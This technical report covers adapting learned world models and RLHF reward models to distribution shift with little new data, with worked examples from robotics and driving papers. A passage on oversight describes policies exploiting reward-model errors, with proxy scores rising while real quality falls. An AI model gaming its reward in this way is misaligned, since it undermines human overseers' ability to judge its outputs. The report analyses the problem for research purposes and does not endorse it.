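# Adapting world models and reward models to distribution shift with little data

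## World models, reward models and distribution shift

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. A reward model is a learned model that scores outcomes or answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Robots, game-playing programs and chatbots rely on one or both. Both kinds of model are trained on a fixed dataset, and they become less accurate when the environment, the agent's behaviour or people's preferences no longer match that data. Researchers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use a distribution shift. Collecting a new training set after every shift would take too long and cost too much, so more and more researchers are studying how to adapt either model using a few new recordings of the agent at work or a few new human judgements.

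### A world model and its planner

Take a robot arm on a table, with one cheap camera pointed at it and the job of picking up a cup and putting it down somewhere else. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built a world model for jobs of this sort. Its encoder is a neural network with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets). The encoder turns each camera frame into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises what is in view. The predictor, a separate network of about 300 million parameters, takes the latent state and an action and outputs the latent state that should follow a quarter of a second later. An action here is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for how far it opens or closes. In symbols, with $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$ and $a_t$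 for the action,

$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t),$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $f$ the predictor, and the hat marks a prediction. (The real predictor also receives the arm's current position and some earlier frames.) Training adjusts $f$ until $\hat z_{t+1}$ comes close to $z_{t+1}$, the latent state that the encoder computes from the frame that really came next.

A world model that predicts latent states instead of pixels does not need to predict irrelevant details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. It is also faster. On the same graphics card, choosing one action took 16 seconds with the latent-state model and four minutes with a model that generates video.

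A planner, a procedure that tries out candidate actions in the world model before the robot moves, chooses what the robot does. An operator supplies a picture of the goal, such as the cup in the gripper, and the encoder turns it into a latent state too. The planner then draws candidate actions at random (800 at a time in the timed test), runs each through the predictor, and measures how far the predicted latent state is from the goal's. It keeps the best candidates, draws new ones around them, and repeats this ten times. The arm executes the best action, or only the start of the best sequence if the planner was working with longer sequences. Then the camera takes a new frame and the procedure starts again. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. With three goal pictures in a row (cup gripped, cup near its destination, cup in place), the arm succeeded with a cup in 80% of trials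 and with a box in 65%, in two laboratories that contributed no training data.

A goal picture is not always available. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palafox and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses a design that adds two more modules, often called heads. The reward head estimates the immediate reward in the predicted state, and the value head estimates all the reward after that. The planner ranks actions by $r_{t+1} + \gamma v_{t+1}$, where $r$ and $v$ are the two estimates and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts future reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action with a reward of 1 now and a value of 10 later (total 10) ranks above one with 3 now and 6 later (total 8.4). The reward head is trained on rewards from the environment, typically a simulator that computes them, so it is not a reward model as this report uses the term, which means a model that learns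 from people.

The whole loop depends on the predictor being accurate for the robot in use. When its predictions are wrong, the planner still optimises against them, and small single-step errors compound when it plans several steps ahead, as Wang, Bounou and colleagues point out in *AdaJEPA* (2026). Size alone doesn't remove the problem, although the models are growing. *RoboJEPA* (2026), for example, keeps a frozen V-JEPA-type encoder and scales the predictor to billions of parameters.

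### Learning a reward from comparisons

For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposes learning one from user feedback and then training an agent to maximise it, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The first two challenges it lists are the amount of feedback needed and the shift in the distribution of states, which together are roughly the subject of this report.

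Five years later, this had become the main way to turn a raw language model into an assistant, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. People judge outputs of the current model, engineers fit a reward model to those judgements, and further training adjusts the policy (the network that chooses the actions or writes the answers) so that the reward model scores its outputs more highly.

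The judgements are usually comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To build the reward model, engineers typically take a trained language model, remove the layer that outputs the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links these numbers to people's choices. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_0$ with scores $r$,

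$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Suppose one answer scores 3.2 and the other 2.2. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+0.368) \approx 0.73$, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 103.2 and 102.2 would also give 73%, because the formula depends only on the gap. A raw score is therefore uninformative on its own, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a reward model on comparisons held back from training instead.

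Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the answer the person chose and $r_l$ the score of the other. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the higher-scored answer and 1.31 if they pick the other. The gradient with respect to each score is about 2.7 times as large in the second case.

Comparisons don't record how much better the winner was. In an example from Casper and colleagues, option A is always worth 1 to an evaluator. Option B is worth 10, but the evaluator notices this in only 40% of cases and otherwise takes B to be worthless. Comparisons will favour A, which wins 60% of the time, although the expected reward from B is larger. Some annotation schemes ask for the strength of a preference, for instance on an eight-point scale, but Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers still reduce the answer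 to a binary signal before training on it.

### Four kinds of shift

A visual shift changes how observations look but not how the world behaves. Wang and colleagues trained a world model on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block across a surface, then blurred the images, added noise, dimmed the lighting or changed the block's color to red. The error starts in the encoder, which maps an unfamiliar image to a misleading latent state.

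A dynamics shift changes what the same action does. In a simulated maze, the same group cut the agent's mass to a fifth, so a given force moved it faster. In another test, they raised the damping twentyfold, so it lost speed sooner. Individual frames look as they did in training, but the predictor now makes errors.

These two can overlap. Moving the camera changes the image, but it can also corrupt the robot model of Assran and colleagues' predictions of what an action does. The model has to work out from the image which way is "forward" for the arm, often without seeing the arm's base. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all its experiments.

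Reward models also face distribution shifts, including policy-induced shift, in which further training of the policy changes the outputs that the reward model must score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Such a flaw may have little effect while few answers apologise, but it became a serious problem once training had drawn the policy towards apologetic answers.

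A preference shift changes whose preferences, or which criteria, the reward model should represent. Casper and colleagues note that roughly half of the annotators in one early OpenAI project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. A reward model fitted to those annotators may give high scores to answers that don't suit a hospital's doctors, who might want the dose first and the reassurance afterwards. One person's preferences can also change over time.

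After a policy-induced shift, the reward model's old preference comparisons are still true but cover the wrong outputs, whereas after a preference shift, some of them are false. A preference shift is also hard to detect from a handful of labels, because people often disagree anyway. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% in three large RLHF projects, so a new label that contradicts the reward model could easily reflect ordinary disagreement.

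### Fine-tuning, freezing and LoRA

The obvious repair is fine-tuning, or continuing to train an existing model on new data. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. A few new examples are too little data to determine hundreds of millions of weights, so the model may fit accidental features of those examples. Engineers therefore often freeze part of the network, leaving its weights unchanged, and train the rest. Assran and colleagues froze their encoder while they trained the predictor on robot data. Wang and colleagues, by default, update only the last layers of the encoder and predictor.

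Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes all the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer of a neural network is essentially a matrix $W_0$, a table of weights with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. LoRA replaces it with

$$W = W_0 + AB,$$

where $A$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. The number $r$, the rank, is small. (It has nothing to do with the reward $r$ above.) In the robot predictor the internal width is 1,024, so a square layer of that width holds $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024 = 1{,}048{,}576$ weights. A LoRA of rank 8 trains $1{,}024 \times 8$ numbers in $A$ and $8 \times 1{,}024$ in $B$, together 16,384, or about 1.6% of the full layer. The usual recipe sets one of the two small matrices to zero at the start, so that $AB$ is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.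 Deleting $A$ and $B$ restores the original at any time, and an operator can keep a separate pair for each robot or each group of users.

A method that trains 1.6% as many weights may still need as many examples. In the best-known test on language models, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets with the same number of examples, as long as it was applied to all the layers. It fell behind when the dataset outgrew its capacity. LoRA saved memory and storage, so any saving in data has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier training that prepares the model to adapt, or a better choice of examples.

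### What a transition costs, and what a comparison costs

When a robot executes an action, the camera records the true next observation a moment later. This gives a complete training example, called a transition (the state before, the action, and the state after), without anyone having to label it. In the robot model, the encoder turns each frame into a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 numbers per patch, so the predictor has 360,448 numbers to match, four times a second. Neighbouring patches have a lot in common, so these amount to far fewer than 360,448 independent facts, and some designs use much smaller latent states (one model in *AdaJEPA* has 384 numbers). Still, Assran and colleagues needed almost 900,000 frames to train their predictor, which is less than 62 hours of robot video at four frames a second. Collecting transitions also takes time because the robot has to move, and it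 can break things.

A human comparison of two answers has two possible outcomes, so its label carries at most one bit, and usually less. Under a Bradley-Terry model, a true reward gap of 1 means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time. The label then carries about 0.84 bits, part of which is noise in their choices. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the useful part can be smaller still. Suppose one of two fluent answers contains a serious error that most evaluators overlook. The evaluators split nearly evenly, and a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on their labels treats the answers as nearly equal in quality. Each label has almost a full bit of entropy but provides almost no information about which answer is better. In Xing's model, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows as $1/(\beta^2\delta^2)$, where $\delta$ is the real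 difference in quality and $\beta$ measures how much of it evaluators notice. Halving $\beta$ therefore quadruples the number of labels needed.

Human preference data is already expensive. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with much of the early data likely to be thrown away. The responses being compared should also come from the current model or a close relative, so a dataset becomes less useful as the policy changes. Some substitutes are cheaper. In mathematics, a program can often check which answer is correct, and many developers now use another AI model as the judge, but people are still needed to determine what people want.

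This difference in cost matters most for oversight. People can't read all the answers that a language model produces during training, so a reward model stands in for human judgement. Training then searches for outputs with high scores, and an output can score highly either because people would like it or because the reward model overrates it. A more thorough search finds more overrated outputs. The scoring errors are likely to be largest on outputs unlike anything in the original comparisons, which Casper and colleagues call "precisely where the policy will learn to go". Training against an outdated reward model therefore pushes the policy towards the outputs that the reward model scores least reliably.

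Leike and colleagues reproduce an early demonstration from Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score kept rising while the real game score fell sharply. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the same pattern in language models, where the score keeps rising while human-judged quality stagnates or falls. It also shows that unlimited comparisons of the old outputs would not by themselves fix this, because the reward model that fits the old outputs best is generally not the one that fits the new outputs best unless training corrects for the difference.

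A planner can exploit the errors of a world model in much the same way. But when a robot arm misses an object, the next camera frame shows the miss and can be used directly as a training example. A reward model gets no such automatic correction. If the policy finds an answer that scores well but that people would dislike, the high score looks like success until somebody pays a person to compare that answer with another. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed collecting feedback throughout the agent's training, and by 2023 the usual approach was to collect new comparisons after a certain amount of policy training. Casper and colleagues describe the timing as a trade-off, in which collecting comparisons too often wastes labels and collecting them too rarely lets the policy move into regions where the scores are unreliable. If each update needs fewer comparisons, the reward model can be updated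 more often on the same labeling budget.

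## Finding what has changed and deciding what to update

Suppose a robot arm that used to pick up cups reliably starts missing one in three. Somebody may have bumped the camera, a motor may have worn, the cups may be heavier, or the arm may have a new task that its policy wasn't trained on. Each problem needs a different repair. With only a few new trajectories, it makes sense to retrain only the faulty component, so the engineer first has to work out which one it is.

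*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) lists five things that can change: the states in which episodes start, how a state produces an observation, how the robot executes a chosen action, the dynamics, and the reward. An experimenter who doubles gravity in a simulator knows which of these changed, but an operator in the field has to infer it from the resulting data, which Wibowo and colleagues call an open problem. A mismatch in the data can also appear when the environment has not changed, because a new policy may visit states that the training data covered poorly.

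### What prediction error can and can't show

The cheapest warning signal is the world model's prediction error on new transitions. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, built an alarm from this error for a simulated two-legged walker. A fixed threshold would give false alarms, because the error also drifts while the agent is still learning. Yang instead compares each new value of the loss with the last 100 values and accumulates the excess:

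$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5),$$

where $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the loss exceeds its recent average. The alarm fires when $S_t$ passes 8. If a shift raises the loss by two standard deviations and holds it there, $S_t$ grows by 1.5 at each check and passes 8 at the sixth. With one check every 100 frames, that takes about 600 frames. When Yang doubled gravity, the alarm fired 200 to 1,000 frames after the change in three runs, with no false alarm beforehand. The moving baseline has a cost, though. A motor that wears out over weeks would probably raise the baseline along with the error and never trigger the alarm, and Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

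After an alarm, the agent must also decide what to do with its old data. Yang's agent keeps its trained networks but cuts its store of past experience to the latest 10,000 transitions. In the first 30,000 frames after gravity doubled, it averaged a return of 323, against 268 for an agent that kept all its data and 171 for one that restarted its dynamics model from scratch. Over the next 60,000 frames, the restarted agent nearly caught up (441 against 459), while the one that kept all its data stayed at 256. But when gravity rose by only 50%, much of the old experience was still valid, and the agent that kept everything recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded data levelled off near 716.

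Prediction error is harder to interpret because it mixes the effect of a shift with errors the model was already making. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) studied actuator faults, in which a robot executes a rotated, weakened or otherwise distorted version of each command. For the weakest faults, total prediction error separated faulty from normal operation with an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance. A weakened motor can even lower the error, because the arm moves less and the model predicts small movements better.

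The method, ACTUS, keeps only the part of the error that an actuator fault could have caused. It works out how the frozen model's prediction would move if the commands were slightly rotated, stretched or weakened. For movement in a plane, this gives four directions in latent space, and ACTUS looks for error along them. Suppose, for illustration, that a latent state has 200 numbers, each with a normal error of variance 1, and a fault adds 4 to the expected squared error. The total rises from 200 to 204, which is too small to notice against a standard deviation of 20. Along the four directions alone, it rises from 4 to 8, against a standard deviation of about 2.8.

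The same calculation also estimates the fault, so the planner can cancel it. If the arm turns every command by 10 degrees, the planner turns each command back by 10 degrees before sending it. In the simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, this raised success from 65% to 86% without changing any of the world model's weights, compared with 87% when there was no fault. Five methods that adapted the world model instead gained at most 2.3 points. The comparison favours ACTUS somewhat, because every test fault belonged to the family it assumes and the other methods replanned less often than their usual 30 times per episode. The comparison also pooled 50 simulated episodes that shared a fault. On a cube-moving task, a single robot needed up to 16 consecutive episodes to get 86% of the gain it would have got from knowing the true fault.

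Li and colleagues also tried the method on a real arm whose base joint was 10 degrees off, an error that the arm's joint sensors did not detect. They estimated the offset at 10.1 degrees from the wrist camera, and correcting for it cut the median reach error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm. The dynamics model still worked, so it did not need retraining.

When the world model is at fault, its error can combine an offset shared by all actions with a part that depends on the action. To separate the two, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, reset a simulator to the same state nine times, tried a different short action sequence each time, and averaged the nine errors to get the offset. In an object-pushing task, the offset made up 43–79% of the frozen model's error, depending on the object's shape. An offset leaves the differences between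 candidate actions unchanged, but it can still mislead the planner, which compares each prediction with a goal. If the goal is at position 10 and every prediction is 2 too high, the planner steers the object to 8.

Correcting an offset shared by all of a model's predictions takes much less data than correcting error that depends on the action. Adding a single offset to every prediction, and re-estimating it during the episode, recovered 91% of the planning gain that one established adaptation method achieved. Action-dependent error barely changed after 10 episodes of training on a new shape and fell by 18% after 100. A real robot can't return to exactly the same state repeatedly, so an engineer usually sees one error per state and has to guess how much of it is due to the offset.

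### Unfamiliar inputs and falling success

A density model describes statistically what normal inputs look like and flags inputs that don't fit. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) fitted density models to the latent states of two simulated robots, a walker and a running "cheetah", under normal conditions, then made the robots' torsos three to eight times heavier. The detectors distinguished the heavier robots from the normal ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99, including at weights Zhao had not used to calibrate them. With the threshold set to give 5% false alarms, they caught more than 95% of the changed samples at every weight.

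The heavier torsos were harder to tell apart. Eight methods for separating the familiar heavy weights from the new ones achieved AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.67. In the walker's latent space, samples for a single weight were spread up to eight times as widely as the distance between the centres of neighbouring weights. Zhao concludes that the encoder's representation is the limiting factor, because every method failed in much the same way.

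Both parts of this result are narrower than the title suggests. Torsos at three and five times normal mass call for an update to the same component, so confusing them may do little harm when choosing what to retrain. The near-perfect detection was for torso mass. A simpler rule, which assigned each latent state to the nearest of three centres (normal, three times and five times the mass), gave mixed results on other changes to the walker. It labelled 99% of states as normal when friction was low or damping doubled. Missing these changes did little harm, because the walker still earned returns of 935 and 976. But when Zhao cut the gear ratio of the motors to 0.3, the return fell to about 63 and the rule still labelled 46% of states as normal.

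Detecting the change was also not enough to recover most of the lost performance. Fine-tuning the main controller on the heavy walker lowered its return under normal conditions by 20 to 50 points, and adding one global correction to all its actions lowered it by 410. Zhao's best method kept the controller frozen and applied a small correction only when it recognised a shift. This preserved normal performance but added just 5 to 8 points to returns of about 26, so the heavy walker still mostly failed.

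The third signal is task success, which measures what the operator cares about but reveals changes slowly. Over 20 trials, a success rate of 65% has a standard error of about 11 points, so even a fall from a precisely known 87% is only about two standard errors. Success can also hold up while a component is broken. In a two-room navigation task, Li and colleagues found success of 75.2% with actuator faults and 76.0% without them, although the faults were detectable. Ignoring such a fault is reasonable until the robot gets a harder task. When success does fall, the drop doesn't show whether the problem is in the predictions, the policy or the goal.

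### AdaWM: the dynamics model or the policy?

Some agents have a trained policy as well as a world model, and either can be out of date. *AdaWM* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simulated car that learned to turn right at a four-way junction and now has to turn left. Fine-tuning only the dynamics model restored performance faster than fine-tuning only the policy or alternating between the two. Other vehicles now approached from different directions relative to the car's path, and the model had seen too little of this to predict it well, although the car's physics had not changed.

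AdaWM decides which component to update at every step of fine-tuning. It uses the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are (zero if they are identical). The rule is to update the dynamics model if

$$D_{TV}(P, \hat P) > C \cdot D_{TV}(\pi_t, \pi_0),$$

and otherwise to update the policy. Here $P$ and $\hat P$ are the pretrained model's dynamics and those of the new task, $\pi_t$ is the current policy, $\pi_0$ is the pretrained policy and $C$ is a threshold chosen by the engineer. With $C=5$, a dynamics mismatch of 0.3 and a policy mismatch of 0.05, the comparison is 0.3 against 0.25, so the dynamics model gets the update. If the policy mismatch grows to 0.08, the right-hand side becomes 0.4 and the policy gets it. Both updates are small. The dynamics model receives a low-rank update, and the policy, a blend of several sub-networks, changes only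 the weights of the blend.

The theorem behind AdaWM bounds the performance loss using the distance between the pretrained policy and the best policy for the new task. That distance isn't known in advance, so the update rule instead uses how far the policy has already moved from its starting point. This is zero at first, so the algorithm updates the dynamics model first whenever it measures any dynamics mismatch, even if the policy is the real problem.

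Wang, Ye and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA. They pretrained on right turns in moderate traffic for 12 hours on one graphics card, then fine-tuned for one hour on each new task. The success rate is the share of trials in which the car reached its goal without a collision.

| New task | No fine-tuning | Policy only | Dynamics only | Alternating | AdaWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, moderate traffic | 40% | 72% | 60% | 52% | 82% |
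| Right turn, dense traffic, another town | 32% | 63% | 48% | 50% | 66% |
| Left turn, moderate traffic | 28% | 61% | 68% | 60% | 72% |
| Left turn, dense traffic | 35% | 61% | 63% | 58% | 70% |

Policy-only fine-tuning beat dynamics-only fine-tuning on the first two tasks but did worse on both left turns, so neither is a reliable default. Alternating between them did worse than the better of the two on every task. AdaWM had the highest success rate on every task, 3 to 10 points above the best alternative. It also had the best time-to-collision, a safety measure for which higher is better, on three tasks, but on the moderate left turn it scored 1.32 and dynamics-only fine-tuning scored 1.39.

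The smaller leads deserve some caution. The paper notes that at $C=100$ the rule should amount to policy-only fine-tuning, yet the success rate on the roundabout was 45% at that setting and 72% with policy-only fine-tuning. A very small $C$ should favour updating the dynamics model, but the paper attributes the weaker results at $C=0.5$ to too few dynamics updates. Values of $C$ between 2 and 50 gave success rates of 51–85%, mostly above 60%. AdaWM also far outperformed two existing driving systems, UniAD and VAD, whose success rates on the new tasks were 4–15%, but neither was fine-tuned, so this mostly shows that fine-tuning helps.

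### SimDist: pretrain everything in simulation, then update the dynamics

In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) decide in advance what to update. They use their framework, SimDist, to train a complete world model in a physics simulator, and they assume that the dynamics will be the part that is wrong on the real robot.

Pretraining starts with an expert policy trained by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's exact state, such as friction and the forces on each foot. This training also produces a value function. The team then records simulated runs that mix the expert's actions with those of earlier, less skilled versions of it, and adds bursts of random noise. The runs therefore include mistakes and recoveries, which help the planner identify the many bad actions it will evaluate. For the robot arm, the dataset held 100,000 trajectories per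 task, and only about 36% of the actions were optimal.

The world model learns from these runs using the robot's own sensors instead of the exact state. It has an encoder, a dynamics model (the predictor), a reward head, a value head and a base policy that suggests actions to the planner. A further encoder summarises the recent past. Leaving out some indices, the pretraining loss adds up four errors over a short horizon:

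$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \sum_i \Big( \|\hat z_i - E(o_i)\|^2 + c_1(\hat r_i - r_i)^2 + c_2(\hat v_i - v_i)^2 + c_3\, m_i\|\hat a_i - a_i\|^2 \Big).$$

The first term compares predicted latent states with encoded ones, and the next two compare predicted rewards and values with the simulator's. The last trains the base policy to copy the expert, with $m_i$ equal to 1 for undisturbed expert actions and 0 for all others. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ balance the terms. On the real robot only the first term remains:

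$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} = \sum_i \|\hat z_i - E(o_i)\|^2,$$

and training changes only the dynamics model. The robot works for a while under its planner, adds the recordings to its dataset, trains the dynamics model on them and goes back to work. Failed attempts are as usable as successful ones.

Freezing the encoder gives the dynamics model fixed targets and keeps the latent states in the form that the reward and value heads were trained on. The heads can also stay frozen, because the planner needs only a correct ranking of plans, which they can provide even if their estimates are somewhat wrong in the real world. If one plan is really worth 8 and another 5, estimates of 6 and 3 lead to the same choice. The dynamics model has less room for error, since the planner will choose the wrong step if the model predicts that a foot will grip and it slips. The dynamics model is also the easiest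 part to correct, because every transition shows the actual next state within a fraction of a second. Correcting a value function requires working out which early actions led to success much later, and a few dozen episodes contain little evidence about that.

Levy and colleagues tested SimDist on four real tasks. A robot arm inserted a square peg into a hole or screwed a leg into a table, with starting positions spread over a square either 2 or 35 cm wide. A four-legged robot walked up a slippery Teflon-covered slope with plastic wrapped around its feet, or crossed two overlapping pads of memory foam, which the simulator did not model. Levy and colleagues report using 15–30 minutes of real data per task, but their detailed results for the walking robot used 35.7 minutes on the slope and 32.1 on the foam. For the arm, they plot progress over up to about 120 episodes, with an update after every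 20.

On the slope, the robot failed all 15 trials before fine-tuning and succeeded in 14 afterwards. On the foam, it went from 5 successes out of 15 to 15. IQL, a reinforcement-learning method that fine-tuned a policy on the same amount of data, succeeded in 0 trials on the slope and 6 on the foam. A similar method, RLPD, also scored 0 on the slope, and on the foam it made the robot too unstable to evaluate. Across all the tasks, SimDist typically scored about twice as high as any baseline. The baselines on the arm included a method that transfers only the simulated value function, and two systems (Diffusion Policy and $\pi_{0.5}$) that imitated 100 human demonstrations. The walking tests are the cleaner comparison with reinforcement learning because all methods there shared SimDist's reward head, whereas on the arm IQL and RLPD learned from only a success signal.

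Prediction error fell along with the failures. On a held-out slope recording, the average latent prediction loss dropped from 0.076 to 0.019. Before fine-tuning, the model predicted that the front left foot would hold its position. Afterwards, it predicted the slip, and the planner chose steps that allowed for it.

The team also tested their decision to freeze parts of the model. When they let the encoder train on real peg-insertion data as well, performance collapsed completely. They attribute this to the frozen reward and value heads receiving latent states unlike any they had trained on. Unfreezing the value function made the robot lose much of what it had learned in simulation. They did not try unfreezing the reward head, because the real robot had no reliable reward labels to train it with.

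SimDist needs little real data, but it depends on a very large amount of simulated data. The team pretrained separate models on less data and tested them in simulation. Peg insertion succeeded in 90% of trials with the full dataset, 72% with half of it and 6% with a tenth. Success on the table leg task fell from 85% to 61% to 2%. Variety mattered as much as quantity, since the peg success rate was only 10% with a dataset of the original size that contained only expert actions. The walking robot was far less sensitive to these cuts in data, with an average reward of 22.8 on the full dataset, 22.7 on half and 19.4 on a tenth. These tests measure the pretrained model before it is used on a real robot, so they don't show how far extra real data could make up for weaker pretraining.

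Freezing the value function can also limit how much the robot improves. Once the robot performs well, the value function from simulation may give good and very good trajectories similar scores, and better predictions then no longer help the planner choose between them. Levy and colleagues expect that getting close to perfect success may require updating parts of the value function too. Freezing the encoder can cause a different problem when the camera images change. If the encoder represents the new images incorrectly, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$ trains the dynamics model to predict those incorrect representations. SimDist varies the images heavily during pretraining to guard against this, but that helps only with the kinds of variation included.

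So updating only the dynamics will probably work well when the images are familiar but the consequences of actions are not. For other shifts, the best choice differs. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports that tuning only a network's early layers can beat tuning all of it when images are corrupted. In tests of AdaJEPA, Wang and colleagues found that updating any of the sets of layers they tried beat leaving the model frozen, and that the best set depended on the environment. Another option is to freeze both the encoder and the predictor and train small added blocks called residual adapters, as in *Sandwich-Residuals* (2026).

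### From symptom to component

The table lists what to suspect first. Tests on real robots support the rows on actuators and dynamics, but the advice on changed images and the value function is more tentative.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to update first | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images look different, but the robot moves as before | Visual shift | Early encoder layers, or the camera setup itself | *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* |
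| Every movement is turned or scaled in the same way | Actuator fault | The commands, with the world model frozen | Li and colleagues |
| Images are familiar, but actions have unexpected effects, such as slipping | Dynamics shift | The dynamics model | Levy and colleagues |
| Predictions are accurate, but a trained policy acts badly in a new task | Outdated policy | The policy | Wang, Ye and colleagues |
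| Predictions are accurate, but the planner can't tell good plans from better ones | Value function at its limit | Parts of the value function, if reward labels exist | Levy and colleagues |
| A detector fires, but success has not fallen | Shift that this task tolerates | Nothing yet; check again before a harder task | Li and colleagues |

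## Updating a world model after every action

SimDist's robot arm made 20 attempts between updates. AdaJEPA, Wang and colleagues' method, instead updates the world model after every action, using only what the agent has seen in the current episode (one attempt at one goal). In most of the tests, an episode produced at most 20 transitions, so the method has very little data to work with.

### The AdaJEPA loop

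AdaJEPA repeats five steps until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time:

1. The planner searches for the action sequence whose predicted latent states come closest to the latent state of the goal picture.
2. The agent executes the first chunk of that sequence, which covers five time steps of the simulator.
3. The agent stores the result as a transition in a buffer, which keeps the five most recent transitions and drops older ones.
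4. AdaJEPA takes one gradient step to reduce the model's prediction error on the buffer.
5. The planner plans again, from the new observation and with the updated model.

Storing transitions and updating the model are the additions, and the rest is ordinary model predictive control. With $B$ for the buffer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(o_i,\,a_i,\,o_{i+1})\in B} \big\| f(E(o_i), a_i) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E(o_{i+1})\big)\big\|^2 .$$

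This is essentially the loss from pretraining, so the method needs no rewards, labels or demonstrations.

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient, which makes training treat the target as a fixed number. If the model predicts 3 and the encoder computes 5 from the real next picture, the update can move the 3 towards the 5 but can't directly move the 5 towards the 3. This guards against collapse, where the encoder turns every picture into the same latent state, making the next state perfectly predictable but the model useless for planning. Removing the stop-gradient made little difference, probably because one small step on a few layers is unlikely to cause collapse.

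After each episode, AdaJEPA discards the buffer and the updated weights, and the next episode starts from the pretrained model. A bad update therefore does no lasting damage, and the model can't forget its old conditions. But an agent with a permanently worn motor has to learn about the wear again in every episode.

### Results by kind of shift

AdaJEPA helped a lot in unfamiliar mazes. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 25 maze layouts and tested it on five new ones with two planners. One planner samples candidate actions, as described earlier. The other improves a single action sequence, using gradient descent to reduce the predicted distance to the goal. The table gives success rates for the gradient planner. Both adapted versions also update the last stage of the encoder.

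| Maze condition | Frozen model | Last predictor layer adapted | First predictor layer adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layouts | 53.3% | 66.0% | 78.7% |
| One-fifth of the mass | 77.3% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Twenty times the damping | 77.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| No change | 82.7% | 83.3% | 84.0% |

The changes in mass and damping lowered the frozen model's score by only about five points, so adaptation had little to recover. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may already infer the new dynamics from the three recent frames in its input. Each figure comes from 150 episodes, and results varied by several points between random seeds, so the small gains could be noise. The gain on new layouts is too large to be noise. The sampling planner also improved on new layouts, from 49.3% to 70.7%.

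Adaptation nearly doubled the success rate at pushing blocks of unfamiliar shapes. It also added more than 20 percentage points on the shapes the model had trained on. Wang and colleagues attribute this second gain to specialisation, since a model trained on four shapes can tune itself to the one it is pushing. Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GOALPOST*, reproduced the gains and found that incomplete training also contributed. The released model had completed only three of the five training epochs (passes through the data) in its configuration. When they trained it further, success without adaptation rose from 33.3% to 43.3%, and the gain from adaptation shrank to 15.5 points, from 25.4 in their main test. The gain also depended on the definition of success, which required both the block and the pusher to end up in the right place. Counting only the block cut the 25.4-point gain to 11.7.

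AdaJEPA clearly helped with blur, noise and poor lighting. It helped much less when the block or the fixed T that serves as a visual reference was changed to red. The model may rely on color to tell the two apart, and a few gradient steps can't easily teach it another way.

### Layers, time and training data

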